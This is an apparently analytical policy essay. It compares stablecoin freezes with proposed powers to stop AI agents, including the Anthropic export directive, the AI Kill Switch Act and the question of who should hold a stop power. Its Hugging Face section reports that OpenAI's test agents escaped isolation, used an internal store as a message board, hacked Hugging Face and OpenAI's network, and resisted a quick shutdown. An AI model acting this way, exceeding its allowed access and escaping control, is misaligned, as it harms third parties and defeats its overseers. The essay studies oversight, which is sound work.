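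Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick rescinded the bans on June 30. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, almost 19 days after it disappeared. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

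Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models, share information about jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had already been working with the government on testing, but these promises went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. A company whose best product is switched off is in a weak position to refuse such requests. No public evidence shows that officials had an improper purpose, but an unpublished order would have made one harder to detect.

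Like the freeze of Zama's pooled contract, the directive cut off bystanders, in this case American users. Zama's users regained access after a weekend because a judge had set a hearing date, but Anthropic had no hearing date and had to negotiate.

The harm to each bystander was probably smaller in Anthropic's case, since customers could switch to its other models, while Zama's users had no other way to reach their USDC. The underlying problem is also easier for an AI company to fix. It could sort its users by nationality if it checked their documents in advance, whereas Zama's pool is a single balance in Circle's records. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need such controls. Document checks would reduce users' privacy.

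Officials can sometimes get a model delayed without issuing an order. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI complied under protest. Perez notes that this request rested only on voluntary agreements.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, stopped an attack by AI agents without knowing who was running them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

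OpenAI missed some early chances to stop the agents. Its technical report, published in August, describes an alert on June 27 about suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found agents using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. On July 5, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet.

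Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material to help them with the test. The company's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company had reported the attack to the police but still did not know which model was behind it.

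Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. OpenAI had removed such restrictions for the attacking agents.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, while looking into a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already revoked two of them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack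 for a week* cites a slightly different account from two people who told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its agent after reading Hugging Face's July 16 post.

OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21. By then it had stopped the test, but it needed nine days to find all the models and shut them down, even though it owned both the models and the computers. On July 23 it believed it had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 it found another version and shut that down too.

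Hugging Face was in a worse position than most victims of a stablecoin theft. Someone whose USDC is stolen may struggle to get an answer from Circle, but they know that Circle issued the tokens and can follow them on the public ledger. Hugging Face did not know which company to call. It could only shut the agents out of its own systems, which protected Hugging Face but left OpenAI's tests running. On July 19, agents in those tests broke further into OpenAI's own network.

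A register of agents, like the one Blycha and colleagues propose, might help a victim find the right company. It would help less if the agent had escaped from a test, because its developer would have had little reason to register it for use outside the test.

On June 27, OpenAI had a warning and the authority to stop its own agents, but its staff misjudged the danger. Until July 20, a government with the power to order a shutdown would have faced the same difficulty as Hugging Face, because nobody could have told it which company to give the order to.

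### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that they also cited the June directive. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

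The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted or similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The government would update these definitions every year. As they stand, they would cover the largest AI providers but not the manufacturer with the purchasing agent. They might also exclude a developer that only publishes open-weight models.

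A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to take any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

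- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

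Only the second trigger requires any harm, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as one over AI that can cause catastrophic harm. On a plain reading, a customer-service agent that pursued an unintended goal by giving away free shoes could meet the fourth trigger. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

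A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its records, tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The government then checks the company's compliance, by inspection if necessary. Violating this part of the bill could cost up to $20 million a day.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to respond, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court. It also sets no expiry date for the order, whereas temporary restraining orders do expire. Deployers and users may receive a notice, but the bill gives them no right to petition.

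Lieu and Moran's bill would probably not have authorised the June directive, because a user's jailbreak isn't the same as a model pursuing an unintended goal, and nobody had reported a harmful result. The bill doesn't take away any existing power, so officials could still have used export controls.

The Hugging Face case is less clear, because the agents were taking part in a structured test. The bill exempts red-teaming, but defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, which these agents had left. It also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could have relied on that phrase. The bill might not have covered the model that drove most of the attack, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't offer to anyone. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial product.

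The House has not voted on the bill. By October 5 it had at least 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic Caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress hasn't passed it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

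## What does the freeze record teach about designing a stop power?

The AI Kill Switch Act would not specify how long a shutdown order lasts or what has to happen before the system can run again. Crypto developers have faced similar questions for about a decade, and their emergencies provide some evidence about the answers.

### Scope and authority

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by who can use them and by how much they stop, with five levels of scope. The right-hand column below adds rough equivalents for AI, which are not part of their study.

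| Scope | What someone stops in crypto | Rough equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A whole blockchain, such as BNB Chain during a theft in October 2022 | A data centre |
| Asset | One token, wherever people hold it | One model, for every customer |
| Protocol | One application, such as a lending platform | One company's agent service |
| Module | One function of an application, such as withdrawals | One tool, such as the ability to place orders |
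| Account | Particular addresses | One agent's or customer's credentials |

The power may belong to a few key holders who can act immediately, like the people who approve Tether's freezes. It may also belong to a delegated body, such as a security council with a limited mandate, or require a vote of everyone with a stake in the system. The categories overlap, and Elem and Talmon list Tether's and Circle's freezes under both "asset" and "account".

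Researchers collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of them. Someone used such a power in 130. The researchers then verified the timing, scope and outcome of 52 interventions, which they chose for the quality of the records rather than at random.

| Who acted | Verified cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
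| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Response time runs from when someone raises a credible alert, not from the start of the theft. By that measure, Tether's 23 minutes in the Binance case was about typical for key holders.

The percentages in the last column are average scores, not the share of cases that succeeded. The figure for votes averages only five scores (100, 100, 100, 73 and 66), so it is weak evidence that votes contain harm best.

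The case that scored 73 shows the problem, because its score reflects money that was frozen before anyone voted. In May 2025 thieves took $220 million from Cetus, a trading platform on the Sui blockchain. The operators who process Sui's transactions froze $162 million of it, or about 73%, by refusing to handle any transactions from two of the thieves' addresses. A later vote, with 90.9% of the stake in favour, authorised the recovery of the frozen money.

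In another of the five cases, on Gnosis Chain, an earlier freeze held $9.4 million for about a month until the community approved a change to the blockchain's rules to recover it. Elem and Talmon accept that these cases mostly concern recovering money. The cases are some evidence that a vote is a good way to decide what happens to frozen money, but the vote could wait only because someone else had acted quickly.

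The gap between delegated bodies and key holders is also weak evidence, because one group has only nine cases and projects that can afford a security council may be better prepared in other ways.

### What a stop power costs

Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as a formula:

expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over every type of emergency, of probability × (time to contain × damage rate + disruption)

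The standing cost is what people lose because the power exists, even if nobody uses it. For example, they may trust the system less or avoid building on it. Disruption is the harm that using the power does to uninvolved people.

Suppose a provider, a council or a court could hold the power to stop a group of AI agents. The numbers below are invented. Costs are in millions of dollars a year, and each year has a 20% chance of one emergency. The last three columns give the expected cost if the agents do $0.01 million, $1 million or $20 million of damage an hour.

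| Holder | Standing cost | Hours to contain | Disruption | Cost at 0.01 | Cost at 1 | Cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.80 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Council | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Court | 0.2 | 72 | 2 | 0.74 | 15.0 | 288.6 |

At the highest damage rate, the sum is 3 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 20 + 4) = 5.8 for the provider and 1 + 0.2 × (1.5 × 20 + 2) = 7.4 for the council.

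When the agents do $10,000 of damage an hour, three days of waiting costs $720,000, and the court is the cheapest option. At $1 million an hour, the court is too slow and the council is cheapest. At $20 million an hour, the extra hour the council needs costs more than it saves, so the provider is cheapest. The council becomes cheaper than the court at about $57,000 an hour, and the provider becomes cheaper than the council at $12 million an hour.

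The formula counts disruption only in a real emergency, so it leaves out the cost of stopping something that was doing no harm, which is what Conduit accuses Tether of. Suppose the provider makes a wrongful stop every two years, at a cost of 4 each. That adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to its annual cost. The council spends longer examining the evidence and makes one every ten years, at a cost of 2, which adds 0.2. At $20 million an hour, the provider then costs 7.8 and the council 7.6, so the council is now cheaper. The provider would be cheaper only above $21 million an hour.

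The best choice can therefore depend on the rate of wrongful stops, which is exactly the number nobody has for Tether's freezes.

Another weakness is that the formula counts disruption only once, however long the stop lasts. Elem and Talmon argue that extending a pause from one hour to three doesn't triple the harm. That is reasonable for hours but not for months. If a wrongful stop costs a deployer $4 million at first plus $0.1 million a day, the total is $5.4 million after two weeks and $40.5 million after a year. The formula also lets damage grow without limit, although a thief can't take more than the available funds.

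The researchers describe the standing cost and disruption as aids to thinking, since nobody can measure either with much confidence. The formula still helps show a safeguard's trade-offs. A second approval, for example, lengthens the time to contain but should reduce wrongful stops.

The freeze record directly supports four design rules: narrow scope, checks for shared infrastructure, notice with a right of appeal, and published counts. It only suggests two others, that holds should expire and that someone should compensate the people they harm. The case for safe halts and restart conditions comes mostly from other industries and from research on agents.

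### Narrow scope

When Tether freezes one address instead of pausing USDT, everyone else can still make payments. In the 52 verified cases, narrower interventions didn't appear to be less effective. Those aimed at accounts or single functions had an average success of 43.5% and a median time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for those aimed at whole applications or networks.

These differences are too small to show that narrow stops work better. The times are also hard to reconcile with the 30-minute median for key holders, who made nearly three quarters of the interventions. Median success was low for both types, at 25.8% for narrow stops and 10.0% for broad ones. Elem and Talmon used the breadth of each stop as a stand-in for harm to bystanders, which they didn't measure directly.

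A stop can also be too narrow. In November 2025 Sonic Labs, which runs a blockchain, froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours. The suspect used signed permissions to move money through an address that wasn't frozen, and 78.5% of it escaped the freeze. USDT's `transferFrom` function has a similar gap. A stop should therefore have the narrowest scope that works, and finding that scope takes preparation.

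Agents are difficult to stop because one agent's mistake can spread to others. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a corrupted schedule. Blocking the planner's output worked if a second agent, the assistant, had not yet read the schedule. If the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, 13 faulty lamp commands still got through. Blocking every device command stopped those 13, but also all ten commands from a third agent that had never seen the schedule.

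Airlock, the researchers' own system, records which agent has read what. It blocked the faulty lamp commands and let the other ten through. This precision requires every agent to send its messages and actions through the system's software. Zhan and colleagues also assume that the agents aren't actively trying to evade it.

Anyone who orders a broad stop should have to explain why a narrower one won't do. Perez describes how the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. A judge blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A provider would make a similar assumption if it cut off all its customers because one customer's agent had misbehaved.

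### Checks for shared infrastructure

The holder of a stop power should find out who else depends on a target before stopping it. That check would probably have spared the DFINITY bridge, but it would not have been enough for Zama's pool, because Circle couldn't freeze just one depositor's share.

The check takes time, during which stolen money may move. And if issuers refused to freeze pools, thieves would put their money in them. Where a pool has an operator who can block only the suspect's share, that would be better. Zama says its contracts record a separate balance for each address, and after the freeze it announced that they would automatically copy any freeze Circle places on a depositor's address. It also planned a compliance council to answer legal requests. If this system had been in place in May, a court could have held the disputed $12.5 million without freezing anyone else's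 money. It wouldn't work for a pool like Tornado Cash, which has no operator.

Agents that serve several companies raise the same issue. Blycha and colleagues would void every credential derived from the one withdrawn, which works well if each agent has a single supervisor. *VERA* examines what happens when some agents have more than one. It replays 500 runs of agent workflows and finds 320 cases in which cutting off everything downstream would have disabled an agent that someone else still authorised. The researchers chose the workflows themselves, so this doesn't show how common shared agents are in practice.

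The remedy of sparing any agent with another valid source of authority can fail if two withdrawals arrive together. Suppose two manufacturers share a freight agent and both withdraw their authority at the same moment. If the system checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other manufacturer still authorises the agent, and leaves it running. The system has to consider both withdrawals together to stop the agent.

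A similar check will miss a sub-agent registered with another company if the provider searches only its own register.

### Notice and appeal

In the best-documented cases, a hearing date helped holders more than a judge's advance approval of the freeze. The Zama and LIBRA freezes both ended at a hearing, while Conduit says it is still waiting for a reason or a date from Tether. These are only a few cases, and all involve enough money to pay for lawyers.

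Appeals also uncover mistakes at AI companies, as Anthropic's reversals of its bans show.

A provider can give notice immediately after a stop, stating its scope, who requested it and the rule that allows it. The main risk of giving more detail is that an attacker learns what the monitoring can detect. The provider could name the account and the suspicious action without explaining how it detected the action.

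Reviewing appeals is expensive when there are hundreds of thousands of them, so the deadline for deciding each one should depend on what the user stands to lose. A company whose AI agent has stopped halfway through a purchase needs an answer the same day, while someone locked out of a free chatbot can usually wait. Perez argues that everyone affected by an emergency order should be able to get prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that right to the company that receives the order but not to its customers.

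### Published counts

Anthropic publishes how many users appeal and how many succeed, but Tether publishes neither figure for its freezes. A useful report would give the number of stops, who requested them and on what legal basis, how long they lasted, how many people appealed, and the reason for each reversal.

AI has no public ledger of stops, but *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes logging every withdrawal of an AI system's permission to operate. The log would be public, and nobody could secretly alter it. There is no evidence yet of how well such a log would work.

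Publishing the figures immediately could tip off suspects, though a delay of a few months would remove most of that risk. A more difficult problem is that a company judged by its reversals can improve its record by refusing to reverse anything. An independent audit of randomly chosen stops, like the one suggested earlier for Tether, would make that harder.

### Holds that lapse

An issuer or provider could be allowed to freeze funds or stop an agent on its own judgment for a short time, and the stop would then end unless an outside authority confirmed it. This would let the company act quickly while limiting how long a mistake can last. Courts and regulators already use the idea, as in the 14-day limit on restraining orders issued without notice. Perez notes that under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court isn't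 practicable.

There is no well-documented case of a stablecoin issuer whose own freezes expire this way, so we can't tell from the record how well expiry would work. But in the Thai businessmen's case, a judge issued the seizure warrant 16 weeks after the freeze, and in one US forfeiture case the gap was eleven months. A 14-day limit would have released the money in both cases unless the authorities had moved faster. They might well have done so with a deadline, but probably not every time.

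The Multichain theft is a harder case for a strict time limit, which would have released $63 million to hackers whom the US government couldn't identify. Showing that the money is stolen should therefore be enough to confirm a hold, even if nobody knows who stole it.

Renewal can also become a habit. Elem and Talmon point out that Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. After the judge blocked the US drilling ban, officials withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt. Perez would require new evidence that a stop is still necessary before anyone could renew it.

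Putting an expiry date on the power itself, rather than on each order, can leave nobody able to act in an emergency. Balancer, a trading platform, let its team pause each pool of money only during a limited period. When thieves exploited a flaw in November 2025, that period had ended for some older pools, and nobody could pause them. The team did pause newer ones. Elem and Talmon conclude that such a power should end only once a system has passed set security tests, and that any council holding it should need regular reauthorisation.

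For AI agents the hold could be much shorter than 14 days, since a deployer may lose business every hour the agent is stopped. When the hold expires, the deployer should be free to restart the agent, but it should not restart automatically, because the work it left unfinished may have changed in the meantime.

### Compensation

In the worked example, wrongful stops add $2 million a year to the cost of giving the provider a stop power. The deployers it wrongly cuts off bear that cost, so the provider has little reason to spend money preventing wrongful stops. If the provider had to compensate those deployers, it would have reason to spend up to $2 million a year on checks that prevented the mistakes.

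The freeze record shows a need for compensation but gives less guidance on how to provide it. The $100 bond in the LIBRA case was far too small to cover the defendants' likely losses, and the court lifted the Zama freeze before anyone could test the plaintiffs' offer to advance money to other users. Perez finds that AI laws do not settle who is liable for a wrongful stop.

Liability could also make the provider hesitate. At $20 million an hour, an extra half-hour delay in an emergency would cost $10 million. With a 20% chance of an emergency each year, that averages $2 million a year, which would cancel the whole gain. Circle's request for a safe harbour suggests that fear of lawsuits affects how quickly companies act.

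An insurance fund that all providers pay into could reimburse deployers without punishing any one provider for a quick decision. It would also give each provider less reason to be careful, unless providers with more wrongful stops paid more. A fixed payment for each day of a wrongful stop would mean small deployers didn't have to prove how much business they lost, which is difficult for Conduit. It still wouldn't cover people who have no contract with the provider, such as the manufacturer's suppliers.

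### A safe halt

A frozen balance stays intact, so issuers have had little reason to think about how to stop safely. Other industries learned to think about it from accidents. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked an oil train above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec, without setting enough hand brakes. As Perez recounts, firefighters responding to a fire in the locomotive followed railway instructions and shut it down, which cut off the supply to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian regulators responded with rules for securing a train after it has stopped.

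For an agent, the equivalent is dealing with actions it has already started. Deleting the last few steps from its record doesn't undo them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this doesn't restore a changed file or take back a message sent to another company. It cites evidence that queuing an agent's outside actions and checking them before they take effect reduces irreversible mistakes.

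It helps to know in advance which actions are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each of an agent's tools come with a declaration of whether its actions can be undone. The manufacturer's purchasing agent might be able to cancel a freight booking without charge but need the supplier's agreement to return 500 motors. Its operators could then let it book freight on its own but require approval for large orders.

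Some software can also take corrective steps automatically, such as cancelling the booking when someone stops the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this the hardest of its six controls to support, because every tool involved must offer a way to reverse its actions. Many tools won't, especially those owned by other companies.

As a simpler protection, Perez suggests requiring a delay before the most serious actions become final. A bank could hold a large transfer for an hour, for instance, or a storage company could keep deleted files for a month. Legitimate transfers would take longer too. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations run by token votes, adds that a delay helps only if someone can notice the problem and has the authority to cancel the action in time.

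Operators also need options between doing nothing and a full shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a series of steps, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and ending it. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for stopping the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. This responsibility would often fall on both the deployer and the company that hosts the agent, so they would need to agree beforehand on who does what.

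### Conditions for restart

Restarting a dangerous machine takes more care than unfreezing a token. After two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It set no end date for the ban and lifted it 20 months later, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again.

OpenAI's hacking test shows the risk of restarting agents too soon, since they reached the internet the day after the company resumed it.

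Restoring an agent from a saved copy can cause trouble even if the copy is perfect. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the restored agent may combine memories and outside events that never existed together. If the manufacturer restores its purchasing agent to the morning before it changed suppliers, the agent's memory will show the old standing order still in place, and it may order the motors a second time. Someone has to compare the agent's memory with the actual state of its orders before it resumes work.

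Under Perez's proposal, a stop order would specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met. Setting these terms at the start also limits the pressure on a company to make wider promises, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 directive. If the directive had listed its conditions, Anthropic could have met them and asked for the ban to end. But officials may not yet understand the danger when they order the stop, so they would need the power to add conditions later, giving reasons that someone else can review.

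## Who should hold the power to stop AI agents?

Even if a stop order has a narrow scope, an expiry date and a right of appeal, someone has to issue it. Most people in this debate want a way to stop a dangerous agent, but they disagree about whom to trust with that power.

### Providers

An AI company that runs its own model can cut off an agent within minutes, and it usually knows the model better than any outsider. In January 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials in an email that the limits Anthropic proposed came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The email appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

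Tether has similar discretion over USDT. It froze the Binance thieves' tokens 23 minutes after a warning, faster than a court could have acted. But Conduit says it has waited more than a year for Tether to explain a freeze. An AI provider with the same discretion could stop an agent just as quickly and give no explanation.

The main objection is that this gives a private company power over public decisions. Thayer (2026) makes this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A hospital that runs its admissions on one company's model could make the same objection.

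Providers can reply that they don't have to keep a switch in every deployment. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a court filing that it can't see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, though the dispute continued after the filing.

### The Pentagon rulings

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

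Officials feared a kill switch, among other things. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. A Pentagon memorandum said this raised doubts about whether the company "would cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that officials had misunderstood the episode.

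The designation rested on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against the company. The law at issue in that court covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

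Anthropic told the judges that it has no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". For the majority, a provider's ordinary ability to retrain its model was therefore enough to make the provider a security risk. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

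In California, Judge Rita Lin had ruled for Anthropic on August 27 under the other, narrower law and the Constitution. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract and that the company had no technical way to enforce them.

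Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Two of the government's actions don't fit a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and right after it, the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals majority had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower law, but the judges disagreed about the Constitution. The majority found that the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that hearing the company after excluding it was enough. Lin found unlawful retaliation and no urgency that justified skipping a hearing beforehand.

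The appeals ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

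The appeals court ruled on what the Pentagon may refuse to buy and did not decide who may stop an AI agent. But its reasoning creates a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to suspend accounts and shut systems down. A provider that built those controls into a military deployment would give officials a better reason to call it a supply chain risk than they had with Anthropic. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves technology companies unsure which contract terms are safe. Congress could remove the conflict by specifying that controls required by law don't count as a supply chain risk.

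### A government agency

The Act's sponsors would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that as models become more capable, "their ability to break free from their controls grows with them". OpenAI's decision to let its hacking test continue after the first warning supports the sponsors' position, because an official would have had less reason to protect the company's research schedule and more reason to think about outsiders.

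The closest precedent in the record of stablecoin freezes is OFAC's sanctions list, which both issuers now follow without asking for proof. This automatic compliance makes the list effective against criminals, but it left honest Tornado Cash users with no protection from an unlawful listing.

Critics also fear favouritism. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities when it issued the June directive against Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

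The order also had an official explanation. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But when officials are already feuding with a company, outsiders can't easily tell whether an order is justified or vindictive.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the more practical concern that businesses may be unable to operate if the government stops a model they depend on. The bill requires a proportionate response and lets the Secretary slow a system down instead of shutting it off, but that would help a business only if officials used the milder option.

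### A legal process

In June, Anthropic called for a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Amodei had made a similar proposal days before the directive. His proposal would let the government block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government would still hold the power, but officials would have to meet a published standard, and someone else could check whether they had.

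Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, argues that if Washington wants to switch leading models on and off, Congress has to create a framework with real standards and a defined process. Rozenshtein considers the June directive's legal basis plausible but calls the order "standardless". The "kill switch" in the essay's title refers to the directive's effect, and Rozenshtein doesn't recommend a switch or choose who should hold one.

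The directive shows why. The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Anthropic therefore had to immediately obey an order whose legal basis nobody had tested.

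Circle's policy of freezing only when the law compels it is the nearest equivalent among stablecoin issuers. The Drift theft and the freeze of 16 businesses' wallets showed that requiring a legal order can result in late stops and wrong ones.

Judges may also be reluctant to overrule officials who cite national security. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict. The court issued its final ruling 200 days after Anthropic filed its challenge. In the meantime, Anthropic could ask only Hegseth to reconsider, and he refused.

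Supporters of a legal process can answer that a judge could review the decision after the agent is stopped. In the Zama case, Circle froze the contract on a Friday and the court lifted the freeze on Monday. An AI law could similarly allow an immediate stop and require a hearing within days, led by someone who had no part in ordering the stop.

### Deployers

The deployer knows what its agent is for and can stop it without affecting anyone else's agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director or public official could not approve an agent without "measures that bound its authority and permit its revocation". Their AULA design would write those measures into contracts that software can enforce.

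If Anthropic's account is right, only the Pentagon and its contractors could stop the Claude models they had deployed. A deployer with enough bargaining power can thus hold the kill switch instead of the provider, though it still depends on the provider for the next version.

After the Drift theft, Circle similarly suggested that trading platforms build their own circuit breakers. But the thieves had gained control of Drift itself, so they might have been able to disable its circuit breaker too. An agent that gains administrator access to its deployer's systems would pose the same problem.

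Deployers may also not know they have agents to stop. Blycha and colleagues believe that employees in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A deployer may also have little reason to stop an agent it profits from, even if the agent is harming someone else.

Legal liability could change that. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, companies that test or deploy agents will have a stronger reason to watch them. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which applies even to careful companies, could discourage people from using agents unless they can limit and insure the risk. Liability also depends on tracing the agent to its deployer, which Hugging Face couldn't do.

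### A council or several signatories

A stop could instead require several people or bodies to agree. Suppose three bodies separately consider each request. Each body wrongly approves 5% of requests to stop a harmless agent and wrongly refuses 10% of requests to stop a dangerous one. These figures are invented, and the table assumes the bodies make mistakes independently.

| Who must approve a stop | Harmless agents stopped | Dangerous agents left running |
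|---|---|---|
| A single body | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree before stopping an agent leads to fewer wrongful stops than relying on a single body, and leaves fewer dangerous agents running. Letting any one of the three stop an agent alone nearly triples the wrongful stops compared with a single body, while requiring all three to agree leaves more than a quarter of the dangerous agents running. The number of bodies that hold the power therefore matters less than how many of them have to agree.

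The benefit disappears if all three trust the same bad evidence, as the judge and Circle apparently did when they relied on the plaintiff's expert and froze the DFINITY bridge. Agreement also takes time, as Tether's second approvals show.

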